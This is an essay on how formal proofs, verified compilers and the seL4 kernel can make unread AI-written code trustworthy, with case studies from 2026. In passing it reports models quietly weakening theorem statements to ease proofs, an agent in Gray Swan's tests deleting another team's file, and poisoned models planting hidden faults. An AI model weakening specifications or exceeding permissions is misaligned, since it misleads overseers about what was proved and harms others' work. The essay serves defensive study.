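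Claude completed a proof of roughly 7,800 lines in about four days. The developer wrote none of it, but told Claude which part to prove next and explained the reasoning in English when it got stuck. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months. At CompCert's rate of 42,000 lines in three person-years, 7,800 lines would have taken one person almost seven months, though Claude had a closely related proof to copy from. The developer later had models extend the result to programs that run forever and to a richer source language. This was more frustrating, and the developer found GPT-5.4 considerably better at it than Claude.

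Such a proof must pass Rocq's checker no matter who wrote it, so the compiler's users don't need to trust Claude's reasoning. But the developer warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a statement to make it easier to prove, so users still need to read the theorem.

A proof could have caught some of the bugs in Claude's C compiler, such as its use of a division shortcut on numbers too large for the shortcut. A simulation proof has to cover every number, so an agent trying to prove the shortcut correct would have gotten stuck on the large ones and discovered the mistake. When people had to write every line of proof, this was too much work for most projects. If agents can do most of that work, a proof may become a realistic requirement for an AI-written compiler, whose input language already has a formal definition.

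### Unread source code under a verified compiler

Suppose an agent writes a C program, nobody reads it, and CompCert compiles it. The binary will do what the source code specifies. If the source code contains a backdoor or charges customers twice, the binary will too.

The guarantee also requires that the source code has no undefined behavior. If a program writes outside an array on some input, the guarantee doesn't hold for that input. MTU uses an analysis tool, Astrée, to rule this out rather than relying on people to read the code. Astrée reports every operation that might be undefined, along with some false alarms. MTU also limits its programmers to a small and simple part of C. An unread program could go through the same analysis, and an agent could rewrite the code until no alarms remained, which programmers tend to find tedious, especially when an alarm is false.

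For most AI-written software, replacing GCC with CompCert would make little difference. CompCert's manual says that in everyday software, the bugs a compiler introduces are negligible compared with those already in the source code. Marcozzi and colleagues' study of Debian packages supports this. For a company that doesn't read its agents' code, that code is a much bigger risk than GCC.

This changes once somebody proves something about the source code, because an ordinary compiler could then break a guarantee that took great effort to establish. Suppose an agent writes a booking system in C, along with a proof that it never confirms the same seat for two customers. If CompCert compiles the program, the proof also covers the assembly code. People can then rely on that guarantee without reading the C or the assembly, though somebody still has to read the statement about seats that was proved.

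## seL4, a kernel proved correct down to its binary

A correct binary can still go wrong if the operating system that runs it has a fault. An operating system's core, the kernel, decides which program runs next and which parts of memory each program can use. The processor enforces those decisions on ordinary programs, but the kernel runs in a privileged mode with access to everything. The kernel can stop a calendar program that tries to write to another program's memory, but nothing stops the kernel from writing there by mistake, which could make any program on the machine go wrong.

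A common precaution is to make the kernel small. A microkernel keeps a few basic jobs, such as scheduling, protecting memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest, including nearly all device drivers, to ordinary programs. This limits the damage from a faulty driver, but a small kernel can still have bugs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels. Gernot Heiser belongs to the group in Sydney that wrote the seL4 microkernel and proved it correct in 2009.

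### One kernel call at three levels

seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, explain how they described it at three levels of detail in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and proved that the levels agree.

For example, the kernel schedules threads, which are sequences of instructions that it can start and pause. Suppose an audio thread with priority 5 and a backup thread with priority 3 are ready to run, while a network thread with priority 7 is waiting for a message.

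| Level | Size | Threads that may run next |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | Audio, backup or idle |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle | Audio |
| Implementation | 8,700 lines of C | Audio |

The abstract specification lets the kernel run any ready thread, or an idle thread that does nothing. The executable specification, which a tool generated from a working Haskell prototype, requires the kernel to search a set of queues, one for each priority, from the highest down. If the network thread, which isn't ready, is still in its queue, the kernel removes it and moves on to the audio thread. The programmers wrote the C version by hand, using arrays and linked lists.

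Suppose a program calls the kernel to raise the backup thread's priority to 6. The C code has to take the thread out of queue 3, put it into queue 6 and record the new priority. If the code failed to move the thread, the kernel would keep choosing the audio thread. The proof rules this out, because the executable specification does not allow that choice.

The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification, meaning that it does only what that specification permits. They also proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification too. CompCert's theorem has the same form, and both results are only as informative as their specifications. A kernel that always ran the idle thread would satisfy seL4's abstract rule for scheduling, so anyone who wants to know how the kernel handles priorities has to read the executable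 specification, which is more than twice as long.

Much of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, the scheduling queues must agree with the threads' recorded states. For each invariant, the team had to show that no code in the kernel could break it, even code unrelated to it.

The proof covers anything user programs might do, so if its assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel or trap it in an endless loop, whether through a bug or on purpose.

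### Twenty person-years

The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The team expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six.

Student projects and work on a version for other processors had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof about it began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places someone had forgotten to update. For instance, the ARM interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one line of the kernel checked for zero. Many of these defects could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. The students were using the kernel rather than looking for bugs, so the comparison is a little unfair to testing. Still,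 Klein and colleagues were surprised by how many simple typos the proof also exposed in the executable specification, which they had tested relatively well.

At that stage people still had to trust GCC, the hand-written assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Trusting the hardware is a bigger assumption than it may seem, because the list of known errors is often one of the longer sections in a processor's manual (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*).

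### Checking what GCC produced

The seL4 team tried compiling the kernel with CompCert, which seemed the obvious replacement for GCC. The verified kernel crashed at first, because the linker instructions relied on GCC behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee. This was easy to fix. A more serious problem was that kernel programmers break some rules of C on purpose, for example by treating a number as a memory address. As the team understood it, CompCert's theorem doesn't cover programs that do this.

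In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein took another approach and checked the binary that GCC had already produced. They started from a formal model of ARM's instructions, which researchers had compared extensively with real chips. A tool used this model to work out what each function in the binary does, and proved each answer correct. The team then translated both the binary function and the matching C function into the same simple notation, a kind of flow chart. Automatic solvers tried to prove that no input could make the binary function do something the C function doesn't permit.

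For a function like `increment`, the C side would be n + 1, provided the sum doesn't overflow. The 2009 proof had already shown that the kernel never violates such conditions, so the solver could ignore inputs that cause an overflow. Loops were harder to check. If a C loop runs four times, GCC may replace it with four copies of the loop's contents. The checker first has to prove that the loop never starts a fifth round, and can then compare the four rounds with the four copies.

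| | Optimization level 1 | Optimization level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions compared | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
| Skipped | 26 | 62 |

At level 1, 21 of the 26 skipped functions control hardware directly, and the 2009 proof had also assumed those were correct. The other five were three start-up functions and two from an optional fast route for messages. The solvers took 59 minutes on one core of a desktop processor.

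The proof was complete only for seL4 compiled at optimization level 1, which made kernel calls 15–20% slower than the level 2 that developers normally used. By 2014 the checker could handle 214 of 266 functions at level 2. A later project extended the proof to 64-bit RISC-V binaries, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*.

Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs, though the seL4 team had already worked around the ones it knew about. The main benefit is that nobody has to trust GCC for the functions that passed. If GCC inserted a backdoor like Thompson's into one of them, the binary would do something the C code doesn't permit, and the check would fail. An attacker could still target the skipped functions or tamper with the checking tools. Users also have to trust the solvers and the model of ARM's instructions, but these are much easier to examine than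 a whole compiler and linker.

### Keeping programs apart

A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still let one program interfere with another if the specification allows it, so the team proved three more theorems.

Programs on seL4 need a capability, an unforgeable permission, for each thing they use. A policy lists which components may read, write or send messages to which others. The integrity theorem states that a component can change only what the policy allows, whatever code it runs. A companion theorem states that it can't acquire more authority than the policy gives it. Both theorems require a policy that prevents untrusted components from controlling other components or handing permissions to them.

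The confidentiality theorem compares two runs of the machine that start out identical except for a secret that one component holds and another may not read. If everything the second component can read stays the same in both runs, no information about the secret has reached it.

Refinement alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a specification allows a variable to be either 0 or 1. Code that copies a secret bit into the variable satisfies the specification but leaks the secret. The team had to remove all such visible choices from the abstract specification, which took 18.5 person-months, including repairs to the earlier proofs. It also made the scheduler switch between groups of components in a fixed rotation, so that scheduling decisions would not reveal what any group was doing.

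The confidentiality proof took about 41 person-months in all and the integrity proof only seven. Both took little effort compared with the original proof because the team could reason about the abstract specification and rely on refinement to extend the results to the C code.

None of the three theorems covers timing. A program that handles a secret may affect which data the processor keeps in its cache, a small fast memory, and another program may be able to infer the secret by timing its own memory accesses. The formal models can't represent this attack because they contain no clock and hardly any detail about caches. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy*, a set of slides from 2019, still lists timing leaks, caches and start-up code as unfinished work. The confidentiality proof also assumes that devices can't write directly to memory and that the system turns off every interrupt except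 the timer's.

### An attack from inside a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 on aircraft in a program called HACMS. The main targets were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. At the start, a "red team" of professional hackers took over both. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team took over the helicopter in less than an hour.

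Engineers then rebuilt much of the software. The helicopter has a flight computer and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight computer. The engineers installed seL4 on the mission computer with two partitions. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, explains that one held the security-critical code and the other ran the camera software on ordinary Linux.

The red team had the source code and design documents, and had attended design meetings. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the team tried for six weeks to break in from outside and failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the camera partition, where it could run its own code with full administrator rights, but the team still could not reach the rest of the system.

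The team repeated the attack in flight with two test pilots on board. A virus on a USB device was meant to spread through the mission computer, and rogue camera software was meant to redirect the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed, though Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that they compromised some subsystems without affecting the safe operation of the aircraft.

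DARPA overstates the result when it writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck" in their partition. The seL4 proofs depend on the assumptions described above, and most of the tool that assembled the finished system had no proof. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof, and relied on the mission computer to shield it. The tests also deliberately excluded some attacks. The engineers assumed that an attacker could always jam the radio, and that anyone with valid credentials could give any order, including an order to crash.

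In addition to using seL4, engineers had rewritten critical components in a safer programming language and added new authentication. These changes probably explain much of the resistance to attacks from outside. The attack from the camera partition is the best test of the kernel, because the kernel's isolation separated the attackers from the critical code. That attack failed even though the attackers knew the design thoroughly.

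### Confining code that nobody has read

The defenders in HACMS didn't have to read the code in the camera partition, which the attackers had written. Code from an error-prone or even a poisoned AI model is no harder to confine.

Suppose an agent writes a program that sorts insurance claims, and nobody reads it. The company runs it on seL4 with permission only to read incoming claims and write a category for each. If the proofs' assumptions hold, the program can't alter payment records or open a network connection, whatever its code contains. Somebody has to read the policy that sets these permissions, but it should be far shorter than the program. Confinement could also have stopped the agent in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's file, as long as the policy didn't allow the deletion.

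But the program may still put claims in the wrong category. The kernel controls where a component's output can go, but it cannot check whether that output is correct. The Little Bird's camera had the same weakness. It could lock onto a spot on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter would then circle that spot. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the engineer Darren Cofer explains that in this mode "the aircraft is being guided by the camera itself". If a compromised camera supplied false coordinates, seL4 would deliver them unchanged.

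A component can also misuse the output it is allowed to produce. If the claims program chose its categories according to a secret code, it could pass customers' details to anyone who could see the results. The confidentiality theorem doesn't rule this out, because the policy permits that flow of information.

Sometimes a small trusted component can limit the harm from wrong answers. A talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) described separating the software that runs a machine from the software that stops it when a person comes too close. An agent could write the software that runs the machine, and engineers could carefully check the much simpler part that stops it. The unread code could then ruin a batch of products but would be unlikely to injure anyone. This requires a simple rule for what is dangerous and a safe action to take. A machine can usually be stopped safely when someone comes too close,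 but no equally simple rule can identify an insurance claim put in the wrong category.

In a keynote abstract for the same seL4 Summit, Anjana Rajan warns that a system as a whole can remain unpredictable even when each part behaves exactly as proved.

### Isolation in use, 2025 and 2026

Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its existing software for coordinating groups of drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The system completed a simulated surveillance mission. Collins doesn't describe the software as AI-written, but the arrangement would work the same way if it were.

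The closest case to AI-written components involves HAMR, a tool that generates the code connecting a system's components from a model of the system. Engineers can give each component a contract that formally specifies how it should behave toward the others, according to an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2025). A talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) presented a framework in which AI agents help write the models, the contracts and the components' code, and then test and verify the results. Checking components against their contracts could catch some of the wrong answers that confinement can't prevent, but a person would still have to read the contracts.

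Most developers who confine AI agents use Linux. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that restricts what an agent's code can do on a developer's machine, using existing Linux features and no administrator rights. The tool is much easier to adopt than a new operating system, and probably good enough against an agent's accidental mistakes. But its trusted base includes the whole Linux kernel, which Klein and colleagues consider too large to verify. A skilled attacker who found a bug in that kernel might escape the tool's restrictions.

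### When the code changes

If developers change a verified kernel, they have to update the proof. Klein and colleagues give some costs from seL4's early years, measured in one person's working time:

| Change to the kernel | Making the change | Updating the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than a week |
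| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5–2 years |
| Single-use permissions for replies | Not given | About 1 year |

The permissions for replies changed less than 5% of the code, but they took a lot of work because they broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel. The team reruns its proofs automatically after every change, as other developers rerun tests, and by 2014 it was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. The seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel* says that membership fees pay for maintenance and that a tightly controlled process governs changes to the kernel.

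AI may reduce this effort. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* mentions that the researcher Ilya Sergey used AI assistants to write a 39,000-line proof about a programming language in less than a month. At the seL4 team's average of 10,000 lines per person-year, a proof of that length would take one person almost four years. But lines in different proof assistants aren't really comparable, and Sergey's project doesn't show how well AI would repair a large proof whose invariants depend on one another.

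A company that only wants to confine its agents' programs can avoid most of this work. The integrity theorem covers any code a component might run, so an agent could rewrite the claims program every night without anyone changing the kernel, the policy or the proofs. A person would have to look again only when a new version needed permissions the old one didn't have.

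## Proofs written by AI for compiled code

seL4 can confine a program that nobody has read, but confinement doesn't show that the program works. Someone who wants more assurance could ask whoever supplies the program to supply a proof about it as well. Researchers worked out how to do this in the 1990s, but producing the proofs was hard. AI models have since made it much easier.

### A program that arrives with a proof

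In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed proof-carrying code, a method for safely adding outsiders' programs to an operating system's kernel, where one stray memory access can crash the whole machine. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy stating what an added program may do. The program's producer sends a binary with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. A small checker then accepts or rejects the program, regardless of who produced it.

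Proof-carrying code applies to machine instructions, but an example is easier to follow in C. This function returns the middle entry of an array:

```c
int middle(int *t, unsigned n) {
    return t[n / 2];
}
```

The array `t` has n entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and the division rounds down. Suppose the policy says that a program may read only entries that exist. The checker works out from the code that this requires

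⌊n/2⌋ < n.

The statement is false when n is 0, because the function then reads entry 0 of an empty array. No producer can prove a false statement, so this one has to fix the program:

```c
int middle(int *t, unsigned n) {
    if (n == 0) return 0;
    return t[n / 2];
}
```

Now the function reads the array only if n is at least 1, so the checker requires a proof that

n ≥ 1 implies ⌊n/2⌋ < n.

The proof takes two steps. Half of a positive number is less than the number, and rounding down can't make it larger. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules of arithmetic, which is much easier than finding the proof.

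The proof protects the recipient only from what the policy forbids. If an attacker intercepts the program and changes `t[n / 2]` to `t[n]`, the checker will require a proof that n < n, which the attacker can't supply. But a function that always returned 0 would pass, since it never reads the array.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application needs. Checking each proof took between one and three milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed with no further checks. Necula's 1997 paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*, applied the method to machine-code additions to programs in the language ML. Necula and Lee said the main practical difficulty was generating the proofs.

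Language models suit this arrangement well. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code. Similarly, a poisoned model may write a program with a hidden fault, but it can't get the checker to accept a proof that the fault is absent unless the checker itself is flawed.

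### From random tests to theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with random inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work.

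A library can't run by itself, so OSS-Fuzz uses small test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library. For example, one might pass the string to cJSON, a library that reads data in the common JSON format. If nothing crashes, the test has shown that cJSON can handle that one string. The researchers converted such tests automatically into formal specifications of this form:

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally.

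Claude proved that 239 of the test programs exit normally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check in the code for something that should always be true).

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. A proof can cover them all at once. For instance, if a loop reads a string byte by byte, the proof can show that the position starts inside the string, and that if it is inside on one round, it will be inside on the next. This holds for strings of every length. A proof can also rule out a fault that a saboteur has set to trigger on one particular 64-bit number, as long as the fault makes the program crash.

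The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. At 50 lines a page, they would fill 3.6 million pages, so they go unread too. The proof for cJSON had about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. seL4's original proof had 23 lines per line of code. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because Claude's proofs are about finished binaries, which also contain code from the standard C library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, which seems less excessive.

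The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. Nobody can prove that a program never crashes if it crashes on some permitted input, however rare. One of the bugs was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs caused a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. To compare the methods more directly, the researchers planted seven bugs, and random testing missed five.

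An agent that fails to complete a proof may not realize that the statement is false. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, reports that Claude and Codex sometimes spend days trying to prove something untrue, yet find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. In June 2026, the company tested Claude Opus 4.8 on an old bug in Monad's C++ code. Claude missed the bug when given the code and a design document. When given a formal specification and asked to sketch a proof, it produced a bogus one. It found the bug when asked to look for a counterexample to the same specification. The company ran only a few trials, but they suggest that a precise specification can be useful even before anyone has proved anything.

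Most of the theorems in the Anthropic study show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways, but two other results go further. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to the method's published standard. The study also included an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust by AI, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python programs should behave.

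That account could itself have been wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so involved known edge cases. CPython served as the reference for correct results, as GCC did for Claude's C compiler.

### Signal's messages

A program that never crashes can still send a private message to the wrong person. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of much more specific properties than the absence of crashes for Signal, the encrypted messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes applying a system of AI agents to libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol.

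An agent first writes a specification in Lean with guidance from people. Other agents then look for proofs by themselves. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the specification people approved. This prevents the quiet weakening of statements that CertiRocq's developer warned about.

When two people start a conversation on Signal, their phones agree on a shared secret in an exchange called a handshake. After that, the phones keep changing the keys that encrypt the messages. In simplified form, each key comes from the one before it:

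k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), k₄ = H(k₃), and so on.

H is a function that is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A thief who steals k₃ can't work out k₂, so earlier messages stay secret. But the thief can calculate k₄, so the phones also mix in fresh secrets from time to time, which shuts the thief out again.

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties:

- Handshake secrecy means that an eavesdropper can't learn the secret that the phones agree on at the start.
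- Authentication means that the other party really is the person they appear to be.
- Forward secrecy means that stealing today's keys doesn't reveal earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that a conversation can become secret again after a theft.

Cryptographers usually prove properties like these about a protocol's design. A, program that implements the design can still lack them because of a small mistake, such as using k₂ twice or leaving out the fresh secrets. DeepMind's proofs cover ARM machine code, so they also rule out coding mistakes that would break these guarantees. The paper describes them as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

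EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover a harness, a small program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages. They don't cover the rest of libsignal or the app on people's phones. The symbolic proofs also assume perfect cryptography, meaning that nobody can reverse H or learn anything from an encrypted message without the key. These proofs would remain valid even if a flaw in the underlying mathematics exposed the messages. The paper also contains computational proofs, which treat the attacker as a program with limited computing power and put a bound on its chance of success.

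The paper reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof that the agents generated and Lean checked, but DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the number as "over three million". The proofs rest on about 26,000 more lines of specifications and definitions of ARM instructions, which people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines matter more to anyone deciding whether to believe the result, because Lean would reject an error in a generated proof, while an error in a specification might go unnoticed.

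The project took five people four weeks, and humans reviewed about 1% of the material. The total was 20 person-weeks, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4's first proof. The comparison leaves out the cost of running the AI, and the seL4 team also had to build many of its own tools. Even so, a team of five could not have done this much verification until recently.

The team put two old bugs back into the code to test whether the method catches real mistakes, and reports that it found both. Two bugs are a small sample, but this kind of test is useful because a faulty program could satisfy a specification that left out something important.

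### Why prove the binary

Both projects proved something about compiled code rather than source code, which is shorter and easier to follow. If they had proved `increment` correct only in source code, a buggy compiler could still have turned it into code that adds 2.

A proof about the binary starts from its bytes. In a correct build, the first three bytes of `increment` are 8D 47 01, which a formal model of the x86 processor defines as adding 1. The buggy compiler would produce 8D 47 02, which the model defines as adding 2, so nobody could prove that the function returns n + 1. The compiler, assembler and linker are not in the trusted base, because the proof is about the bytes they produced. The seL4 team did something similar by proving that most of the kernel's binary matched its C code, but a direct proof about the binary doesn't need the C code.

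Machine code also has simpler rules than C. A proof about C has to deal with undefined behavior, such as a signed addition that overflows, but a processor gives a definite result for the same addition.

Two other projects show what can go wrong when a proof does not cover the binary. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib written in Lean. The fuzzer ran it 105 million times without finding a memory error in the program's own compiled code, which jmason.ie (2026) calls the remarkable result. It did find two bugs in code the proofs did not cover, including a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A proof about the whole binary would have had to cover the runtime too.

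Category Labs' proof was one step further from the running program. It showed that every transaction Monad accepts will be able to pay its fee, but it applied to a mathematical model of the design. Programmers then wrote the code in C++. It read an account's balance while another transaction might still change it, and didn't record that the result depended on that balance. A transaction later couldn't pay its fee, and one computer on Monad's test network crashed. The company fixed the bug long before the main network opened and later proved that the C++ function matches the model.

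Some current AI work has the same gap. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. With a couple of short prompts, Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite a software library as a formal model, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs. But it doesn't show that the library is correct, because a proof about the model applies to the code only if the two match.

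Source code becomes optional if the proof is about the binary. A developer at zkSecurity uses Claude Code to write RISC-V assembly and prove it correct in Lean, with no C or Rust. The method comes from a 2013 paper that the developer read about ten years ago. The developer had long wanted to try it, but writing the proofs by hand seemed like too much work. Few people could read such a program comfortably, but they wouldn't need to if the theorem were good enough.

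Proving a property of the binary removes the compiler from the trusted base only for that property. Suppose Thompson's compiler builds a login program, and an AI proves that the binary never crashes. The proof could succeed even though the binary accepts a secret password, because accepting one isn't a crash. CompCert's theorem would rule out that backdoor, but it relies on the source code for comparison. To catch the backdoor from the binary alone, someone would have to try to prove a property that the backdoor breaks, such as that the program admits only people who enter their own password.

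### An ordinary PC program from start to finish

Anthropic's proofs are about RISC-V binaries that include a simple C library called musl. Its researchers acknowledge that most people run the libraries these proofs cover on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to verify the kind of program that runs on an ordinary PC. Zellic, a security company, started the project with its partner V12 in mid-September 2026 and published its first results on October 30.

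The theorem covers a whole run of one program, from the moment Linux starts it to the moment it exits. Most of that is code the programmer never wrote. Before the program's main function begins, glibc carries out an elaborate start-up, which typically uses about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl's does on RISC-V. It also picks different versions of common routines for different processors. Zellic had to deal with the version of `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, that glibc chooses for the processor the company was using:

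| Version of `strcmp` | Instructions | Jumps | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| glibc on Zellic's x86 processor | 316 | 45 | 12 |
| musl on RISC-V | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Zellic proved that every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way. The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, but limits what it can do before then, such as what it can print. It also assumes one particular model of processor, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference while the program runs. So the result mainly shows that proofs at this level are feasible on x86. To Leip's knowledge, it is the first published proof of its kind.

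### What people still have to trust

A proof about a binary still depends on several things that the proof doesn't check:

| Trusted part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Machine model | The model says that an instruction leaves a register alone, but the real processor overwrites it |
| Process model | Linux responds to a request in a way that the model doesn't allow for |
| Proof checker | A bug in Rocq or Lean lets a false proof through |
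| Specification | The theorem doesn't say what people think it says |

The first row describes a mistake that Monniaux and Boulmé found in CompCert's definitions of assembly languages. People can guard against such mistakes by running the same instructions on the formal model and on a real chip, then comparing the results. Projects can also share a model, so that a mistake found by one gets fixed for all. RISC-V, for example, has a standard formal description, written in a language called Sail and maintained by a dedicated task group.

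The Ethereum Foundation uses this description in its work on SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The foundation lists what readers must trust, including the tools that translated the Sail description and SP1's own rules into Lean. An error in that translation could produce a valid theorem about a slightly different processor or a slightly different SP1. Readers must also trust any axioms the proofs rely on, which are statements that the checker accepts without proof. One false axiom could make any proof that relies on it worthless.

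The process model has to describe how Linux loads the binary into memory, what happens when the program requests more memory or reads a file, and how the program exits. The Linux kernel itself has no proof. If a kernel bug let another program overwrite this one's memory, the theorem would no longer cover what happened next. seL4 could fill part of this gap, since its proofs cover how it separates programs.

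Leip argues that most of this work has to be done only once. After experts have examined the proof checker and the machine model, everyone can reuse them, and people only have to check the theorem's statement for each new program. That works especially well for Anthropic's no-crash theorems, which all have the same form, but less well for Signal, where people had to decide exactly what "secret" and "authentic" mean before the agents could begin.

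### Beyond the proofs

OpenNET lists three things that Anthropic's proofs leave out: multithreading, dynamic linking and hardware faults. In multithreading, parts of a program run at the same time and may interfere with one another. Monad's balance bug needed this kind of bad timing, which is why only one computer crashed. In dynamic linking, a program loads shared libraries when it starts. Most Linux programs do this, so some of the code they run isn't in the binary that a proof would cover. A fault in a memory chip, for example, can change a stored number.

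The proofs also cover only what the test programs use. If a library has 50 functions and its test program calls 10 of them, the other 40 may still crash. Google and the libraries' developers wrote those tests to find bugs, so the tests tend to focus on code that handles untrusted input. That is probably the right place to start, but an application may use the library in some other way.

A theorem about a binary applies only to those exact bytes. If a company recompiles cJSON with a newer version of GCC, or for an x86 processor, the result is a different binary and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Anyone who compiles the corrected source code still gets the bug fixes, though. Reproducible builds would help, because a user could compare the hash of an installed program with the hash of the binary in the theorem. If they matched, the proof would apply to the installed program.

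This means that constant rewriting adds a lot of proof work. If an agent rewrote an insurance company's claims program every night, seL4's proofs could stay the same, but a proof about the program would have to change with each version. Even an unchanged function might move to a different address, and a proof that mentioned the old address would fail. The agent could repair many of these proofs by itself, since the checker would show where they failed, and nobody would have to read the repairs. Whether repairing the proofs every night is worthwhile depends on how much computing it takes and how much harm a crash would cause.

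For such a program, the no-crash theorem has the advantage that nobody at the company has to write a specification. "The program exits normally on every input" applies to a claims program as well as to a JSON library, and it stays the same when the program changes. Proving it would rule out crashes on malformed claims, including those designed by an attacker. A program that rejected every claim could still satisfy the theorem.

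## Proofs that pass but establish too little

A no-crash theorem obviously covers only crashes, but a useless program can satisfy even a theorem that seems to describe the program's whole purpose.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a company asks an agent for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that the output is always in order. The agent supplies this:

```python
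def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

The proof is valid. A list is in order if no entry is larger than the one after it, and an empty list has no entries to break this rule. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. "Every A is B" is false only if some A isn't B, so it is true whenever there are no A's.

The company needs a stronger condition, and the first few candidates don't work. If the input is 3, 1, 3, these wrong outputs would still pass:

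| Conditions on the output | Wrong output that meets them |
|---|---|
| In order | An empty list |
| In order, and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and using only values from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| In order, and containing each value exactly as often as the input does | None |

The last row allows only 1, 3, 3, so a proof that the routine meets those conditions shows that it sorts numbers. The conditions don't limit how long the routine takes. If it sorted customer records by surname, they would also allow two people called Smith to come out in either order, and someone would have to decide whether that matters.

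An impossible assumption can make a theorem vacuous too. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI models that translate mathematics into Lean. The test deliberately included a false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45.) One model's translation made x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and Lean will accept a proof of it.

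People made such mistakes long before AI models did. In 2001, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first ran formal checks on a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem.

### What "verified" meant for 1,625 programs

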